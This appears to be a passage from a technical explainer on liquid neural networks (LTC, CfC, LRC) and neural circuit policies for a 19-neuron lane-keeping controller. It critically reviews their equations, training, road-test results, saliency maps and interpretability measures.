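Solver steps slow down training. To eliminate them, *Closed-form Continuous-time Neural Networks* (2021) introduces the closed-form continuous-time network (CfC), which calculates the new state directly from the elapsed time *t*. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues developed it in three stages, each moving further from the LTC equation.

The first stage changes the equation. For a single neuron without a connection to itself, the derivation replaces fA with (1/τ + f)A, which makes the equation symmetrical and gives a tidy solution:

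x(t) = (x(0) − A) · e^(−t/τ − ∫f) + A

where ∫f is the sum of *f* over the elapsed time. This is a bigger change than it looks. The solved neuron always settles at *A*, so the example neuron goes to 1 instead of 0.8 when f = 4. When f = 0, it still goes to 1, whereas the LTC neuron returns to 0. The input now controls only the speed and no longer the resting value.

The second stage approximates the integral, which depends on everything the sensor measured in the meantime. The approximation uses only the current input:

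x(t) ≈ (x(0) − A) · e^(−(1/τ + f(I))t) · f(−I) + A

Hasani and colleagues prove that the error is at most |x(0) − A| · e^(−t/τ), and that no smaller bound of this kind holds. This bound, which they call tight, can still allow large errors. With τ = 1 second, it allows an error of 97 per cent of the distance from x(0) to *A* after one camera image and 5 per cent after three seconds. If *f* is a standard sigmoid with a value of 0.8, and *x* starts at 0 with A = 1, then after one image the exact solution is 0.06 and the approximation is 0.81.

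In practice the fit can be better. The researchers checked this on a single neuron, the output neuron of a trained 19-neuron driving network. With the network's parameters inserted, the formula matched the original neuron's output with a mean squared error of 0.006, or a typical error of about 0.08.

The third stage replaces most of what is left with trained networks, because the exponential shrinks so quickly that training signals fade. This produces the CfC formula:

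x(t) = σ(−f · t) · g + (1 − σ(−f · t)) · h

Here σ is the sigmoid, and *f*, *g* and *h* are three networks that share their first layers and take the inputs and the previous hidden state. The sigmoid acts as a gate that mixes *g* and *h*. If g = 0.2, h = 0.8 and f = 4, the state is 0.56 after 0.1 seconds and 0.79 after one second. This design resembles the LSTM (long short-term memory), a widely used recurrent network whose trained gates determine how much of the old state to keep. Razzaq and colleagues point out that these gates already act as learned time constants.

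Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks*, the journal version, claim that the models are between one and five orders of magnitude faster than counterparts based on differential equations. MIT's *Solving brain dynamics gives rise to flexible machine-learning models* reported a gain of 220 times on a medical task. That figure comes from a comparison with a different and very slow model, which needed 22 minutes per pass through the training data. The 2021 preprint also timed the LTC itself, along with the formula from the second stage:

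| Task | LTC | Second-stage formula | Full CfC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular bit streams, accuracy | 49.1% (2.67 min) | 85.4% (0.36 min) | 99.4% (0.75 min) |
| Hospital deaths, AUC | 0.648 (0.5 min) | 0.643 (0.1 min) | 0.839 (0.1 min) |
| Simulated walking robot, squared error | 0.662 (0.78 min) | 0.948 (0.12 min) | 0.643 (0.08 min) |

(AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) Training a CfC was about 4 to 10 times faster than training an LTC. The table also suggests that the trained gates contribute more to the accuracy than the mathematical solution does. On the walking robot, the second-stage formula had an error 43 per cent higher than the LTC's, and only the full CfC matched the LTC.

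For a small driving controller, the speed advantage of CfCs over LTCs matters little after training, because the perception head accounts for far more of the computation. Both LTC-based and CfC-based controllers completed the lane-keeping task on a one-kilometre private road at 30 km/h, so this test gives no reason to prefer either.

### What an inspector loses with a CfC

In an LTC, *A* and τ are constants that an engineer can write down. A CfC replaces them with the outputs of *g* and *h*, which change with every input, so it has no fixed reversal potential and no fixed range for the time constant. Its state still always lies between the outputs of *g* and *h*, because the gate lies between 0 and 1. If *g* and *h* both end in a tanh, the state stays between −1 and 1.

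The CfC formula also loses continuity, which is less obvious. In a differential equation, the state changes only slightly over a short time. In the CfC formula, the gate equals one half at t = 0, so the new state is the average of *g* and *h*, and only training can bring that average close to the previous state. The elapsed time *t* also may not be in seconds. When the exact timing of samples doesn't matter, Hasani and colleagues space *t* evenly between two values that the designer chooses, so *f* can't be read as a rate per second.

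"Closed-form continuous-time neural networks" adds that, under certain conditions, one can run a differential equation backwards from a known state, but one cannot do this with a CfC. Running the equation backwards could help a crash investigator with incomplete logs, although leaky equations amplify errors in reverse. The paper still recommends CfCs when interpretability matters, among other cases. That recommendation is hard to defend from the CfC formula alone, because most of its readable constants are gone.

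Designers may soon no longer have to choose between speed and the original equation. Razzaq and colleagues report that Cantini and colleagues have derived an exact closed form for LTCs and compute it to any desired precision with an efficient recursive algorithm.

### Adding a variable capacitance

Newer work from Vienna goes back to the electrical circuit. Farsang, Neubauer and Grosu introduced the liquid-resistance liquid-capacitance cell (LRC) in 2024, and Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, place it in a common framework with the CT-RNN and the LTC. In an LTC, the input changes the neuron's conductance, the inverse of its resistance. In an LRC, it also changes the capacitance:

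dx/dt = ε · (−σ(f) · x + tanh(u) · e)

The symbol *f* now stands for the total conductance of the leak and all open synapses, and *u* is a similar sum in which inhibiting synapses count as negative. The constant *e* is the neuron's resting potential. The new factor ε is the elastance, the inverse of capacitance, and it depends on the inputs and the states of the neurons:

ε = σ(w + k) − σ(w − k)

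where *w* is a weighted sum of those inputs and states plus a constant, and *k* is a trained width.

The elastance multiplies both terms, so it changes the neuron's speed without changing its resting value, e · tanh(u)/σ(f). In an LTC neuron with one synapse, the two are linked. If σ(f) = 0.8, tanh(u) = 0.4 and e = 1, the neuron rests at 0.5 whatever the elastance ε is. Its time constant is 2.5 time units when ε = 0.5 and 12.5 when ε = 0.1.

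An LRC's time constant no longer has an upper limit. As *w* moves away from zero, ε shrinks towards zero and the neuron almost stops changing. With k = 2, it is 16 times slower at w = 5 than at w = 0. But an LRC needs no special solver. The sigmoids keep the rates below 1, so a single explicit Euler step of one time unit per input can't produce the growing swings described earlier.

Farsang and Grosu trained networks of 19 fully connected neurons to predict a human driver's steering, training each type three times. The two LRC versions had validation losses of 0.139 and 0.142, compared with 0.181 for the LTC and 0.145 for the LSTM. The LRC version with the better neuron-level correlations reached its best result after 22 passes through the data, compared with 59 for the LTC. But when errors on sharp bends counted for more, the LTC had the lowest loss, at 0.010, compared with 0.011 for both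 LRCs and the LSTM. The differences are small and the scores are open-loop, so the LRC is a promising refinement but has not yet been clearly shown to drive better.

Other recent models are also called "liquid" but are much harder for people to interpret. *Liquid Gated Attention* (2026) replaces the integral in the LTC's solution with a trained approximation and expands each neuron's single number to a matrix. Razzaq and colleagues list liquid-inspired models with up to 8.3 billion parameters.

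### What the equations leave unexplained

An engineer with a trained LTC can log a neuron during a drive and calculate at every moment its effective time constant, its resting value and the contribution f(A − x) of each synapse. These contributions and the leak add up exactly to the neuron's rate of change. If the state rises just before the car turns left, the engineer can see which synapse caused the rise. An engineer can also log every number in an LSTM, but the terms don't come with a physical interpretation.

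Some of the constants can't be interpreted on their own, however. If an engineer doubles all of a neuron's reversal potentials and its starting state, and halves the weights that the rest of the network applies to its state, the neuron's values double but every steering command stays the same. The sizes of *A* in two neurons therefore can't be meaningfully compared without those weights. If the weights can take either sign, reversing the signs of all these quantities can turn an exciting synapse into an inhibiting one without affecting the driving.

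The inputs are another gap, because the equation contains no information about what the perception head's unnamed numbers represent on the road.

Feedback is the most serious difficulty because it gives a group of neurons properties that can't be read from any of their constants. The example neuron, with τ = 1 second and A = 1, shows this when its own state controls its synapse through f = 4σ(20(x − 0.4)). If *x* starts near 0, *f* is almost 0 and the neuron stays there. If a brief signal pushes *x* well above 0.4, *f* rises to almost 4 and the neuron stays near 0.8 after the signal has gone. The neuron now has two possible resting values for the same input, and it can store the effect of a signal indefinitely even though its time constant never exceeds 1 second. Razzaq and colleagues cite an analysis by Beer showing that even two CT-RNN neurons can settle at a fixed value, oscillate or switch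 between two resting states, depending on their parameters. Hasani's controller has 19 neurons, so working out its behaviour requires experiments on the whole network as well as analysis of its equations.

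## Wiring and training a small driving controller

The equations in the previous section describe single neurons, but a controller also needs a plan for how its neurons connect. Hasani's 19-neuron controller uses a *neural circuit policy* (NCP), which arranges liquid neurons in four layers with few connections between them. The order of the layers comes from the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*.

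### From the image to 32 numbers

Software standardises each image's brightness and contrast before the perception head's five convolutional layers process it. A layer with a stride of 2 moves its filters two pixels at a time, which halves the width and height of its output.

| Layer | Filters | Filter size | Stride | Size of each result | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 5 × 5 | 2 | 100 × 39 | 1,824 |
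| 2 | 36 | 5 × 5 | 2 | 50 × 20 | 21,636 |
| 3 | 48 | 3 × 3 | 2 | 25 × 10 | 15,600 |
| 4 | 64 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 25 × 10 | 27,712 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 25 × 10 | 4,616 |
| Compression | – | – | – | 32 numbers | 8,032 |

Hasani gives the filters, sizes and strides. The last two columns are calculations that assume the software pads the edges of each image. Under that assumption, the parameters total 79,420, which matches the thesis.

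The fifth layer produces eight maps of 250 values each. For each map, the compression step calculates four weighted sums, which gives 8 × 4 = 32 numbers. Each number depends on only one map but can use every position in it, so it need not correspond to a particular part of the road.

### Connecting the 19 neurons

The 32 numbers serve as the sensory neurons. They are only inputs, so the count of 19 leaves them out. It consists of 12 interneurons, 6 command neurons and 1 motor neuron, which outputs the curvature. Before training starts, a program connects the layers as follows:

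1. It connects each sensory neuron to a fixed number of randomly chosen interneurons.
2. It connects each interneuron to a fixed number of randomly chosen command neurons.
3. It adds a fixed number of connections among the command neurons, choosing both ends at random.
4. It connects a fixed number of randomly chosen command neurons to each motor neuron.

Each connection has an equal chance of exciting or inhibiting the receiving neuron. If step 1 or 2 leaves a neuron without inputs, the program gives it the average number of inputs for its layer.

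The designer therefore chooses four numbers besides the layer sizes. The following choice reproduces the published network almost exactly:

| Connections | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory neurons to interneurons | 32 × 6 | 192 |
| Interneurons to command neurons | 12 × 4 | 48 |
| Among command neurons | 6 | 6 |
| Command neurons to motor neuron | 1 × 6 | 6 |
| Total | | 252 |

This reconstruction has 252 connections, one fewer than the published 253, but it fits the other published counts. Each connection has four trained parameters (its strength, its reversal potential, and the threshold and steepness of its sigmoid), and each neuron has three (capacitance, leak conductance and resting potential). With 252 connections, that makes 4 × 252 + 3 × 19 = 1,065 parameters, the number in the thesis, while 253 connections would make 1,069. With 64 sensory neurons instead of 32, the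 same choice gives 444 connections. The 19-neuron network in a later study, *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses Does it Make a Difference?* (Farsang, Lechner and colleagues, 2024), also has 444 connections and appears to have had 64 inputs.

About three quarters of the connections start at an unnamed output of the perception head, and an average interneuron receives 16 of them. Feedback between neurons can occur only in the command layer, and only if some of its few random connections form a loop. An interneuron can't hold a signal indefinitely, as the self-exciting neuron in the previous section did, so an inspector looking for long-lasting memory only has to examine the six command neurons.

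### The worm reflex behind the design

*C. elegans* has 302 neurons and roughly 8,000 synapses, and biologists have worked out what many of its circuits do. When someone taps its dish, the worm moves forwards or backwards. Touch sensors trigger this reflex through interneurons, which activate the motor neurons for one direction or the other.

In *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed to Learn Simple Robotic Control?* (2018), Hasani, Lechner and colleagues copied the circuit for this reflex and used it to control machines. (They had described a first version earlier that year in *Neuronal Circuit Policies*.) The copy had 11 neurons and 28 synapses. The researchers kept its wiring and changed only the parameters of the neurons and synapses, using random search. The search makes a random change to the parameters and keeps it if the score improves. It tries larger changes after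 a success and smaller ones after a failure. To avoid rewarding lucky runs, it can score a set of parameters by the average of its worst runs.

The copied circuit learned to balance a pole, drive an underpowered car up a hill and control a simulated running robot. It also learned to park a rover in simulation and then parked a real one reasonably well. In pole balancing it scored 1,168, compared with 1,187 for a standard neural network trained with a popular reinforcement learning method.

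The researchers also compared the worm circuit with random circuits of the same size. Over ten attempts each, the worm circuit averaged 866 on the pole and the random circuits averaged 138. This supports the worm's wiring over arbitrary wiring, but the random circuits were a weak baseline. Their only constraint was that no synapse could lead into a sensor, so they weren't guaranteed to have a path from the sensors to the motors.

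The copied circuit accepts only four inputs, but the running robot has 17 sensor readings and six motors. The researchers therefore added one trained layer that reduced the readings to two numbers and another that expanded the circuit's output to drive the motors. The perception head later reduced camera images in a similar way, on a far larger scale.

The group then built networks from rules based on patterns in the worm's nervous system, rather than copying it directly. Hasani tested these networks on a parking robot and a robotic arm, and reports that the parking network still followed a decent path even when the noise was as strong as its output signal. The 2020 design simplified the rules to the four steps above and added the perception head.

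The order of the layers, the neuron model and the idea of sparse wiring therefore come from the worm, but the individual connections are random, so it is hard to argue that evolution has tested the circuit. The name "NCP" can also mislead, because in 2018 it stood for "neuronal circuit policy" and meant a copied worm circuit, which Hasani's thesis calls an "ordinary neural circuit".

### The training recipe

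The software calculates the curvature the human drove by dividing the car's turning rate by its speed. At 4.47 metres per second, a turning rate of 0.09 radians per second gives a curvature of about 0.02 per metre, which matches the 50-metre-radius bend from the first section. Hasani chose curvature as the training target, rather than steering-wheel angle, because the path a given angle produces also depends on speed, tyre slip, the road surface and the weather.

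The researchers made two sets of recordings. The first was about five hours of driving on public roads around Boston in dry, wet and snowy weather. They removed lane changes, crossings and congestion from this set and used it only for open-loop tests. For the road test, they recorded another 94 minutes on the private track itself, using three quarters for training and one quarter for validation.

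Different networks were trained on Boston traffic and tested on a real car, though IST Austria's announcement describes the two steps in sequence and could suggest that the same network did both. According to the code page of ncps, the researchers' software package, the test track is narrower than public roads and has no lane markings, and no model trained on public roads drove well there. The NCP failed to cope with this distribution shift just as the other networks did, and the networks that drove on the track had all been trained on data from it. The road test therefore does not support the thesis's claim that NCPs can control a car in "previously unseen environments."

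The rest of the recipe is fairly ordinary:

- **Sequences.** Each training example is a run of 16 images, or 0.53 seconds, in which the car covers 2.4 metres at test speed. The hidden state starts at zero.
- **Loss.** The squared error counts for more on sharper bends, because the recordings contain few of them.
- **Shadows.** The software draws a semi-transparent black or white line at random across each training image, because trees cast shadows on the track.
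- **Optimiser.** Training uses Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, on 20 sequences at a time. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, is 0.001 for the control network and 0.000025 for the perception head.
- **Stopping.** Training runs for up to 100 passes through the data, with a check on the validation recordings after each one. The NCP's best version came after 55 passes.

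The training sequences are deliberately short. A driver doesn't need images from several seconds ago to keep to a lane, and Hasani argues that a network with a longer memory may learn coincidences in the recordings. But the network drives a whole lap without resetting its hidden state, which is far longer than any training example. The state of an LSTM or CT-RNN could keep growing, so the researchers limited it to between −5 and 5. The NCP didn't need this limit because its equation already bounds the state.

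The stopping rule involved human judgment. According to the thesis, the version with the lowest validation error went into the car. According to the code page, the researchers picked the versions by hand and preferred an earlier one when the errors were similar. This is sensible, but repeating the procedure could produce a different controller. Writing down the rule before the road test would make the choice easier to reproduce.

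The original code runs on TensorFlow 1.14, which is now obsolete. The current version of ncps works with PyTorch, lets the user choose LTC or CfC neurons, and can generate the wiring from the total number of neurons and the number of outputs. New users may not realize that if they specify only the number of neurons, the package connects all of them to each other by default. The result is a liquid network but not an NCP, and it has none of the advantages of sparse wiring.

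### The 2020 lane-keeping study

Hasani's thesis and the journal article *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* compared the NCP with three other networks on the road. The LSTM and the CT-RNN each had 64 neurons and the same design of perception head as the NCP. The remaining network was a large convolutional network (CNN) without memory, based on an earlier driving system. The table shows their sizes and their open-loop errors:

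| Network | Control parameters | All trained parameters | Test error, public roads | Validation error, track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP, 19 neurons | 1,065 | 80,485 | 3.22 | 5.09 |
| LSTM, 64 neurons | 24,897 | 104,317 | 3.17 | 3.70 |
| CT-RNN, 64 neurons | 6,273 | 85,693 | 3.43 | 4.62 |
| CNN | No separate part | 5,068,900 | 4.28 | 6.44 |

The 19 neurons of the control network are a small part of the system. IST Austria puts the total at 75,000 trainable parameters, while the thesis's figures add up to slightly more than 80,000. The control network accounts for 1.3 per cent of them. It has 23 times fewer parameters than the LSTM's control network, but the complete controller is only 23 per cent smaller than the LSTM's, because both need a perception head. The claim that NCPs are up to three orders of magnitude smaller than earlier models therefore applies only to the control part. The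 whole system is 63 times smaller than the CNN.

A mistake in the perception head also reaches the readable neurons as an ordinary-looking number, so inspecting them may not reveal it.

The public-road errors come from ten rounds of training and testing, each with a different tenth of the recordings held back. For all four networks, the standard deviation between rounds exceeded the average error, so the difference between 3.17 and 3.22 is meaningless. Hasani also tested NCPs with fully connected or random wiring, and both had errors of about 5.2. These networks fitted even their training data poorly on average, with a large spread between rounds, so a few failed training runs may explain much of their higher error.

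On the track, the networks controlled the steering while the car drove at constant speed. Each network drove five laps with normal images and two laps at each of three noise levels (a caption in the thesis gives three laps). When the car left the road, the safety driver steered it back and the researchers counted a crash.

The software scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1, then added independent random noise to each, with a variance of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. A variance of 0.3 means a typical change of 0.55, more than half the range from black to white, and would make about 36 per cent of mid-grey pixels darker than black or brighter than white. All networks received the same noise pattern.

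Hasani presents the crash counts in a bar chart without exact figures, and concludes that the NCP resisted increasing noise significantly better than the others. The thesis also examines two places on the track where, at a variance of 0.3, the LSTM and the CNN left the road while the NCP and the CT-RNN stayed on it. IST Austria quotes Lechner as saying that noise became an "insurmountable problem" for other deep networks, but the CT-RNN's performance there suggests that this is an overstatement.

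The LSTM had the lowest error on both sets of recordings, but *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* confirms that it then failed to drive properly under disturbance. The NCP drove better, although its error on the track recordings was 38 per cent higher than the LSTM's. A team that chose its controller by validation error would therefore have put the wrong one in the car. It is better to keep several candidates after open-loop testing and choose between them in closed loop, with disturbances.

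The reason the LSTM failed is less clear. Hasani argues that an LSTM preserves training signals over long periods and so learns misleading long-term patterns, while in an NCP these signals fade quickly. But every recurrent network trained on sequences of only half a second, so none could learn a longer pattern directly.

The two networks also differed in more than neuron type. The LSTM had more than three times as many neurons, and its perception head trained with a learning rate 20 times higher than the NCP's. A head trained at a lower rate might learn features less sensitive to noise, whatever network follows it. The thesis lists only one stopping point per network, which suggests that a single trained version of each drove on the track. With two or three laps per noise level, the study can show that this NCP was more robust than this LSTM, but not that NCPs are more robust in general.

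### Separating the wiring from the neurons

The 2020 study left open whether the liquid neurons or the sparse wiring made the difference. Farsang and colleagues tested the two separately in VISTA, a simulator that creates new camera views from recorded drives, and trained five versions of each network. The parameters in the table are those of the control network, and the noise had a variance of 0.1:

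| Neurons | Wiring | Parameters | Validation error | Crashes without noise | Crashes with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 LTC | NCP | 1,833 | 0.173 | None | None |
| 19 LTC | Full | 6,365 | 0.200 | None | None |
| 19 CT-RNN | NCP | 482 | 0.174 | None | None |
| 64 CT-RNN | NCP | 1,828 | 0.163 | None | None |
| 64 CT-RNN | Full | 8,320 | 0.219 | In winter | In summer and winter |

The results, from 125 test drives per season, suggest that either liquid neurons or sparse wiring alone can prevent crashes at this noise level. The smallest network also stayed on the road, even though it uses ordinary neurons with fixed time constants and has about a quarter of the LTC network's parameters. Liquid neurons did help in bends. When errors on sharp curves counted for more, the 19-neuron LTC network had an error of 0.011, compared with 0.015 for the CT-RNN with the same wiring. Farsang and colleagues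 conclude that both the wiring and the liquid neurons improve performance.

The study weakens one earlier result. Full wiring raised the liquid network's open-loop error by 16 per cent, compared with 61 per cent in 2020, and the fully connected version didn't crash. One possible reason is better training. VISTA placed the car at odd angles to the road so that the networks learned to recover, which they couldn't have learned from recordings of a careful human driver.

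This is only a partial replication. The team included Lechner, Hasani and other members of the original group, ran the tests in a simulator, and left the LSTM out of the comparison. The results therefore don't show whether the LSTM would fail on the track again. An earlier follow-up, *Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), combined two NCPs to imitate the brain's two hemispheres and moved from a simulator to recordings of real driving, so it didn't repeat the road test either.

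Outsiders can check part of the original study. The ncps code page has the training code, 1.5 gigabytes of data from the road tests, and the scripts that plot the crashes. The full archive, around 200 gigabytes, is available only on request and does not include the software that ran in the car.

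## Inspecting a trained policy, neuron by neuron

A 19-neuron controller is small enough for an engineer to log every neuron during a drive and print the results on a few pages. It is harder to find out which neurons the steering depends on, and how. An inspection can go through these steps in order:

1. Record each neuron's state and, in a liquid network, its effective time constant at every image.
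2. Compare the recordings with the bends in the road and with the steering command, and write down a proposed role for each neuron.
3. Compute saliency maps to see which parts of the image the perception head responds to.
4. Change a neuron's state on purpose and check whether the command changes as the proposed role predicts.

The first three steps only produce hypotheses. The fourth tests them.

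### Reading roles from a recorded drive

Hasani plotted the state and response speed of all the neurons along the test track, and described five of them in words:

| Neuron | State | Speed of response |
|---|---|---|
| Interneuron 1 | Rises in left turns | Faster in left turns |
| Interneuron 2 | Rises rapidly in right turns | Not described |
| Command neuron 1 | High on straights, off in left turns | Sensitive on straights |
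| Command neuron 2 | Low overall, with small corrections on straights | Not described |
| Motor neuron | Follows the main manoeuvres | Smoother in turns, roughly constant on straights |

The thesis claims that this kind of interpretation works for every cell and "for the first time, opens the neural networks' black-box nature". The descriptions are plausible, but they rest on recordings from one track. Each test was a counterclockwise lap of the track's outermost path, so the car turned left more than right and always passed the same surroundings at each bend. Interneuron 1 may respond to left turns, or to whatever stands beside the road at those turns. Driving the lap clockwise would help distinguish these explanations, because the left turns would become right turns in the same places.

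The time constants also add less evidence than they seem to. A liquid neuron's speed is partly tied to its resting value, so we should expect interneuron 1 to react faster when it is more active.

### Sixty-four cells against thirteen

*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* compares how concisely the LSTM and the NCP represent driving. It plots the activity of 64 LSTM cells and 13 NCP cells against the steering output, coloured by steering angle. Part of the NCP's advantage here comes from its smaller size, since 13 plots are easier to read than 64 whatever they contain.

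The researchers also used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted combination of neurons that accounts for the most variation in their joint activity. In Hasani's results, this combination accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the NCP, 83 per cent in the convolutional network, 60 per cent in the CT-RNN and 51 per cent in the LSTM. The analysis left out the steering command, so the 92 per cent is a share of the variation in the neurons' activity rather than of "the entire driving profile", which is how the thesis describes it. More relevantly, the NCP was the only network in which this combination took different values in bends and on straights.

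A high percentage makes a network simpler to summarise, but it weakens the claim that every neuron has its own role. If one signal accounts for 92 per cent of the variation, most of the active neurons are probably carrying versions of that signal, although a few neurons with very large swings could produce the same figure. The percentage is also a doubtful measure of interpretability. The convolutional network, with 1,100 neurons in its fully connected layers, scored higher than the 64-neuron CT-RNN, but few engineers would choose to inspect it over the smaller network.

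Another measure in the thesis is the largest change in each neuron's state from one moment to the next. The NCP's activity was the smoothest by this measure, but the result depends on the scale of the states, which differs between network types and which an engineer can change without affecting the driving.

### How VisualBackProp makes a saliency map

Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, describe the saliency method that most of this work relies on. They developed it, mostly at the chipmaker NVIDIA, for debugging networks that steer cars, and it needs less computation than running the network itself. The idea is that a network's deep layers keep mainly relevant information but at low resolution, while the early layers keep fine detail along with much that is irrelevant. The method combines them:

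1. Run the image through the convolutional layers and keep each layer's output after the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.
2. Average all the feature maps in each layer, which leaves one map per layer.
3. Enlarge the deepest map to the size of the one before it. This step uses a deconvolution with all weights set to 1, which spreads each value over the area its filter covered.
4. Multiply the two maps point by point.
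5. Enlarge the product and multiply it by the next earlier map. Continue until the result has the size of the image, then scale it to between 0 and 1.

Suppose the deepest map is (0, 3) and the map before it is (5, 1, 2, 0). With a filter two values wide and a stride of 2, enlarging the deepest map gives (0, 0, 3, 3), and multiplying this by the earlier map, value by value, gives (0, 0, 6, 0). The strongest early response, the 5, disappears because the deeper layer did not respond there.

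Hasani applied the method to the convolutional layers of all four networks from the road test. The NCP's maps highlighted the road near the horizon. The LSTM's maps mostly highlighted the roadsides and changed with the light, and the CT-RNN's maps were inconsistent. The large convolutional network's maps highlighted the roadsides but not the road. Hasani concluded that only the NCP had learned the proper causal structure of lane keeping.

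That conclusion depends on knowing in advance which parts of the image a good policy should use. AIhub's *new sparse rnn architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) quotes Hasani as saying that the team's networks focus on "the curbside and the horizon", which he calls highly desirable. So highlighted roadsides count against the LSTM in one account and in favour of the NCP in the other. The maps also didn't predict failure very well. The CT-RNN's maps were inconsistent, but it stayed on the road at the two noisy places where the LSTM and the convolutional network left it.

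### What the maps leave out

VisualBackProp uses activations but not the weights between them. Bojarski and colleagues define the true contribution of a pixel as its brightness multiplied by a sum over all paths from the pixel to the last convolutional layer. Each connection on a path contributes a factor of

w · a / (a + b)

where *w* is the connection's weight, and *a* and *b* are the activation and bias of the neuron it leads to. They prove that VisualBackProp calculates the same sum with a factor of just *a*, up to a constant. Two equally bright pixels that feed the same neuron through weights of 1 and 0.01 therefore get the same score along those paths, and so would a pixel with a weight of −1, which inhibits the neuron. The paper argues that the difference is small in practice when filters are small. Its experiments show that the maps look plausible and resemble those of a slower method,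 layer-wise relevance propagation, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful.

For a small driving controller, the more serious omission is everything after the last convolutional layer. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021), which also uses VisualBackProp, warns that the method leaves out fully connected layers, so one can hardly say that its maps truly show what contributes to the output. In the 19-neuron controller, the missing part includes the compression to 32 numbers and the entire control network. Reversing the sign of the steering command would make the car steer the wrong way, but the saliency map for any given image would stay the same.

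Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check for such methods in 2018: replace a network's trained weights with random ones and see whether the map changes. If it doesn't, it can't explain what those weights do. VisualBackProp is bound to fail this check when only the control network is randomised, because it never uses that network's weights. Its maps therefore don't faithfully explain a steering command. But the control network influences which features the perception head learns during training, and a map can still show, for example, that the head responds strongly to shadows.

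An engineer can test a saliency map by replacing parts of the image and measuring how much the policy's command changes. If the map highlights the horizon, the engineer replaces that patch with similar scenery from another image, then separately replaces an equally large patch that the map leaves dark. If replacing the dark patch changes the command more, the map is misleading for that image. The replacements should look natural, because the policy was not trained on images with grey rectangles on the road.

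### Scoring how neurons divide the work

Describing neurons by eye is slow and subjective. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, used decision trees instead. They ran a trained policy, recorded the true state of the robot and the response of each neuron, and fitted a tree with at most three levels of tests to predict the response from the state. Each path from the root to a leaf is a readable rule, such as "offset at most 0.2 metres and heading error at most 0.1 radians". The driving neuron described in the first section comes from the same research.

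Three scores measure how cleanly the neurons separate these rules:

- **Variance.** While a rule holds, how much does the neuron's response vary? Lower is better.
- **Mutual information gap.** Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. For each rule, the score subtracts the information in the second-best neuron from that in the best one, and divides by the uncertainty about the rule itself. If a rule holds half the time, that uncertainty is 1 bit, so neurons with 0.8 and 0.5 bits give a gap of 0.3. A correction allows for rules that overlap.
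- **Modularity.** Does a neuron carry information about one rule only? A perfect score is 1.

A neuron can have a high modularity score even when it carries information about more than one rule, because the score squares the information about the other rules. For example, a neuron with 0.8 bits about one rule, 0.4 about another and none about a third scores 0.875. All the networks in the study scored between 0.90 and 0.99.

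Wang and colleagues also measured the number of rules per neuron, the length of each rule and the number of different symbols in the rules. Earlier research had found that these quantities affect how long people take to understand an explanation and how satisfied they are with it.

The study compared six types of network on a pendulum, a simulated running robot and lane following from camera images in VISTA. It examined only four, ten and eight neurons respectively (the command neurons, in the case of the NCP). On the running robot the NCP had the best result on all six measures, though its variance was practically the same as the LSTM's. On the pendulum it led on every measure except variance, where the LSTM was better. Driving gave a less uniform result:

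| Network | Variance | Information gap | Modularity | Rules per neuron | Rule length | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.0124 | 0.135 | 0.970 | 4.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| GRU | 0.0158 | 0.161 | 0.980 | 3.88 | 1.94 | 1.75 |
| LSTM | 0.0172 | 0.195 | 0.985 | 4.25 | 2.06 | 2.38 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.0151 | 0.159 | 0.977 | 5.25 | 2.24 | 2.75 |
| CfC | 0.0191 | 0.139 | 0.968 | 5.50 | 2.43 | 3.00 |
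| NCP | 0.0068 | 0.390 | 0.977 | 4.12 | 2.00 | 1.88 |

(The GRU, or gated recurrent unit, is a simpler relative of the LSTM. The ODE-RNN combines a recurrent network with a neural differential equation.)

The NCP's information gap is twice that of the next network, which is good evidence that its neurons overlap less. But the GRU had the simplest explanations by all three measures, and both the GRU and the LSTM were more modular than the NCP. The CfC did worst on five of the six measures, so being a liquid network is not enough to make a policy interpretable. These results are single values without error bars, whereas the other two tasks had five training runs per network.

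Wang and colleagues conclude that these scores indicate how well people can understand a policy, because ranking the networks by information gap gave a similar order to ranking them by explanation count (rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.77 in driving). This is weak support because the comparison covers six networks, includes no human participants, and takes both sets of numbers from the same trees.

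The researchers also tested whether the rules can be read back from the neurons. Because a car's true state isn't available on the road, they trained a second model to infer the current rule from a neuron's response alone, then measured the share of inferred conditions that were true. In driving, the share was between 52 and 62 per cent, with the NCP at 60 and the GRU at 62. On the pendulum, the NCP reached 47 per cent and the others 24 to 30. If a display in the car translated the NCP's neurons into statements such as "right of the lane centre", about four in ten would be false.

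The trees can only use the quantities that people give them, as the paper acknowledges. If shadows usually fall on the right side of the road and the tree receives only offset and heading, a neuron that detects shadows may look like one that detects when the vehicle is right of centre. Each rule also covers a single moment, so the rules miss anything that depends on a sequence.

One NCP neuron peaked when the running robot was about to trip or flip forwards, and Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring such neurons to detect failures. A neuron can serve as a warning without causing anything, provided that its activity correlates reliably with failures and continues to do so in new conditions.

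### Nine kinds of neuron on the same road

Farsang and Grosu looked for the type of neuron that is easiest to interpret when wiring gives no help. All their networks had 19 fully connected neurons and drove one kilometre in VISTA, in summer and in winter. For every neuron, they calculated the absolute correlation between its activity and the policy's steering output, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The labels below follow the order of cell types in the paper's table of validation losses:

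| Cell | Main feature | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Three gates | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| GRU | Two gates | 0.395 | 0.368 |
| MGU | One gate | 0.383 | 0.411 |
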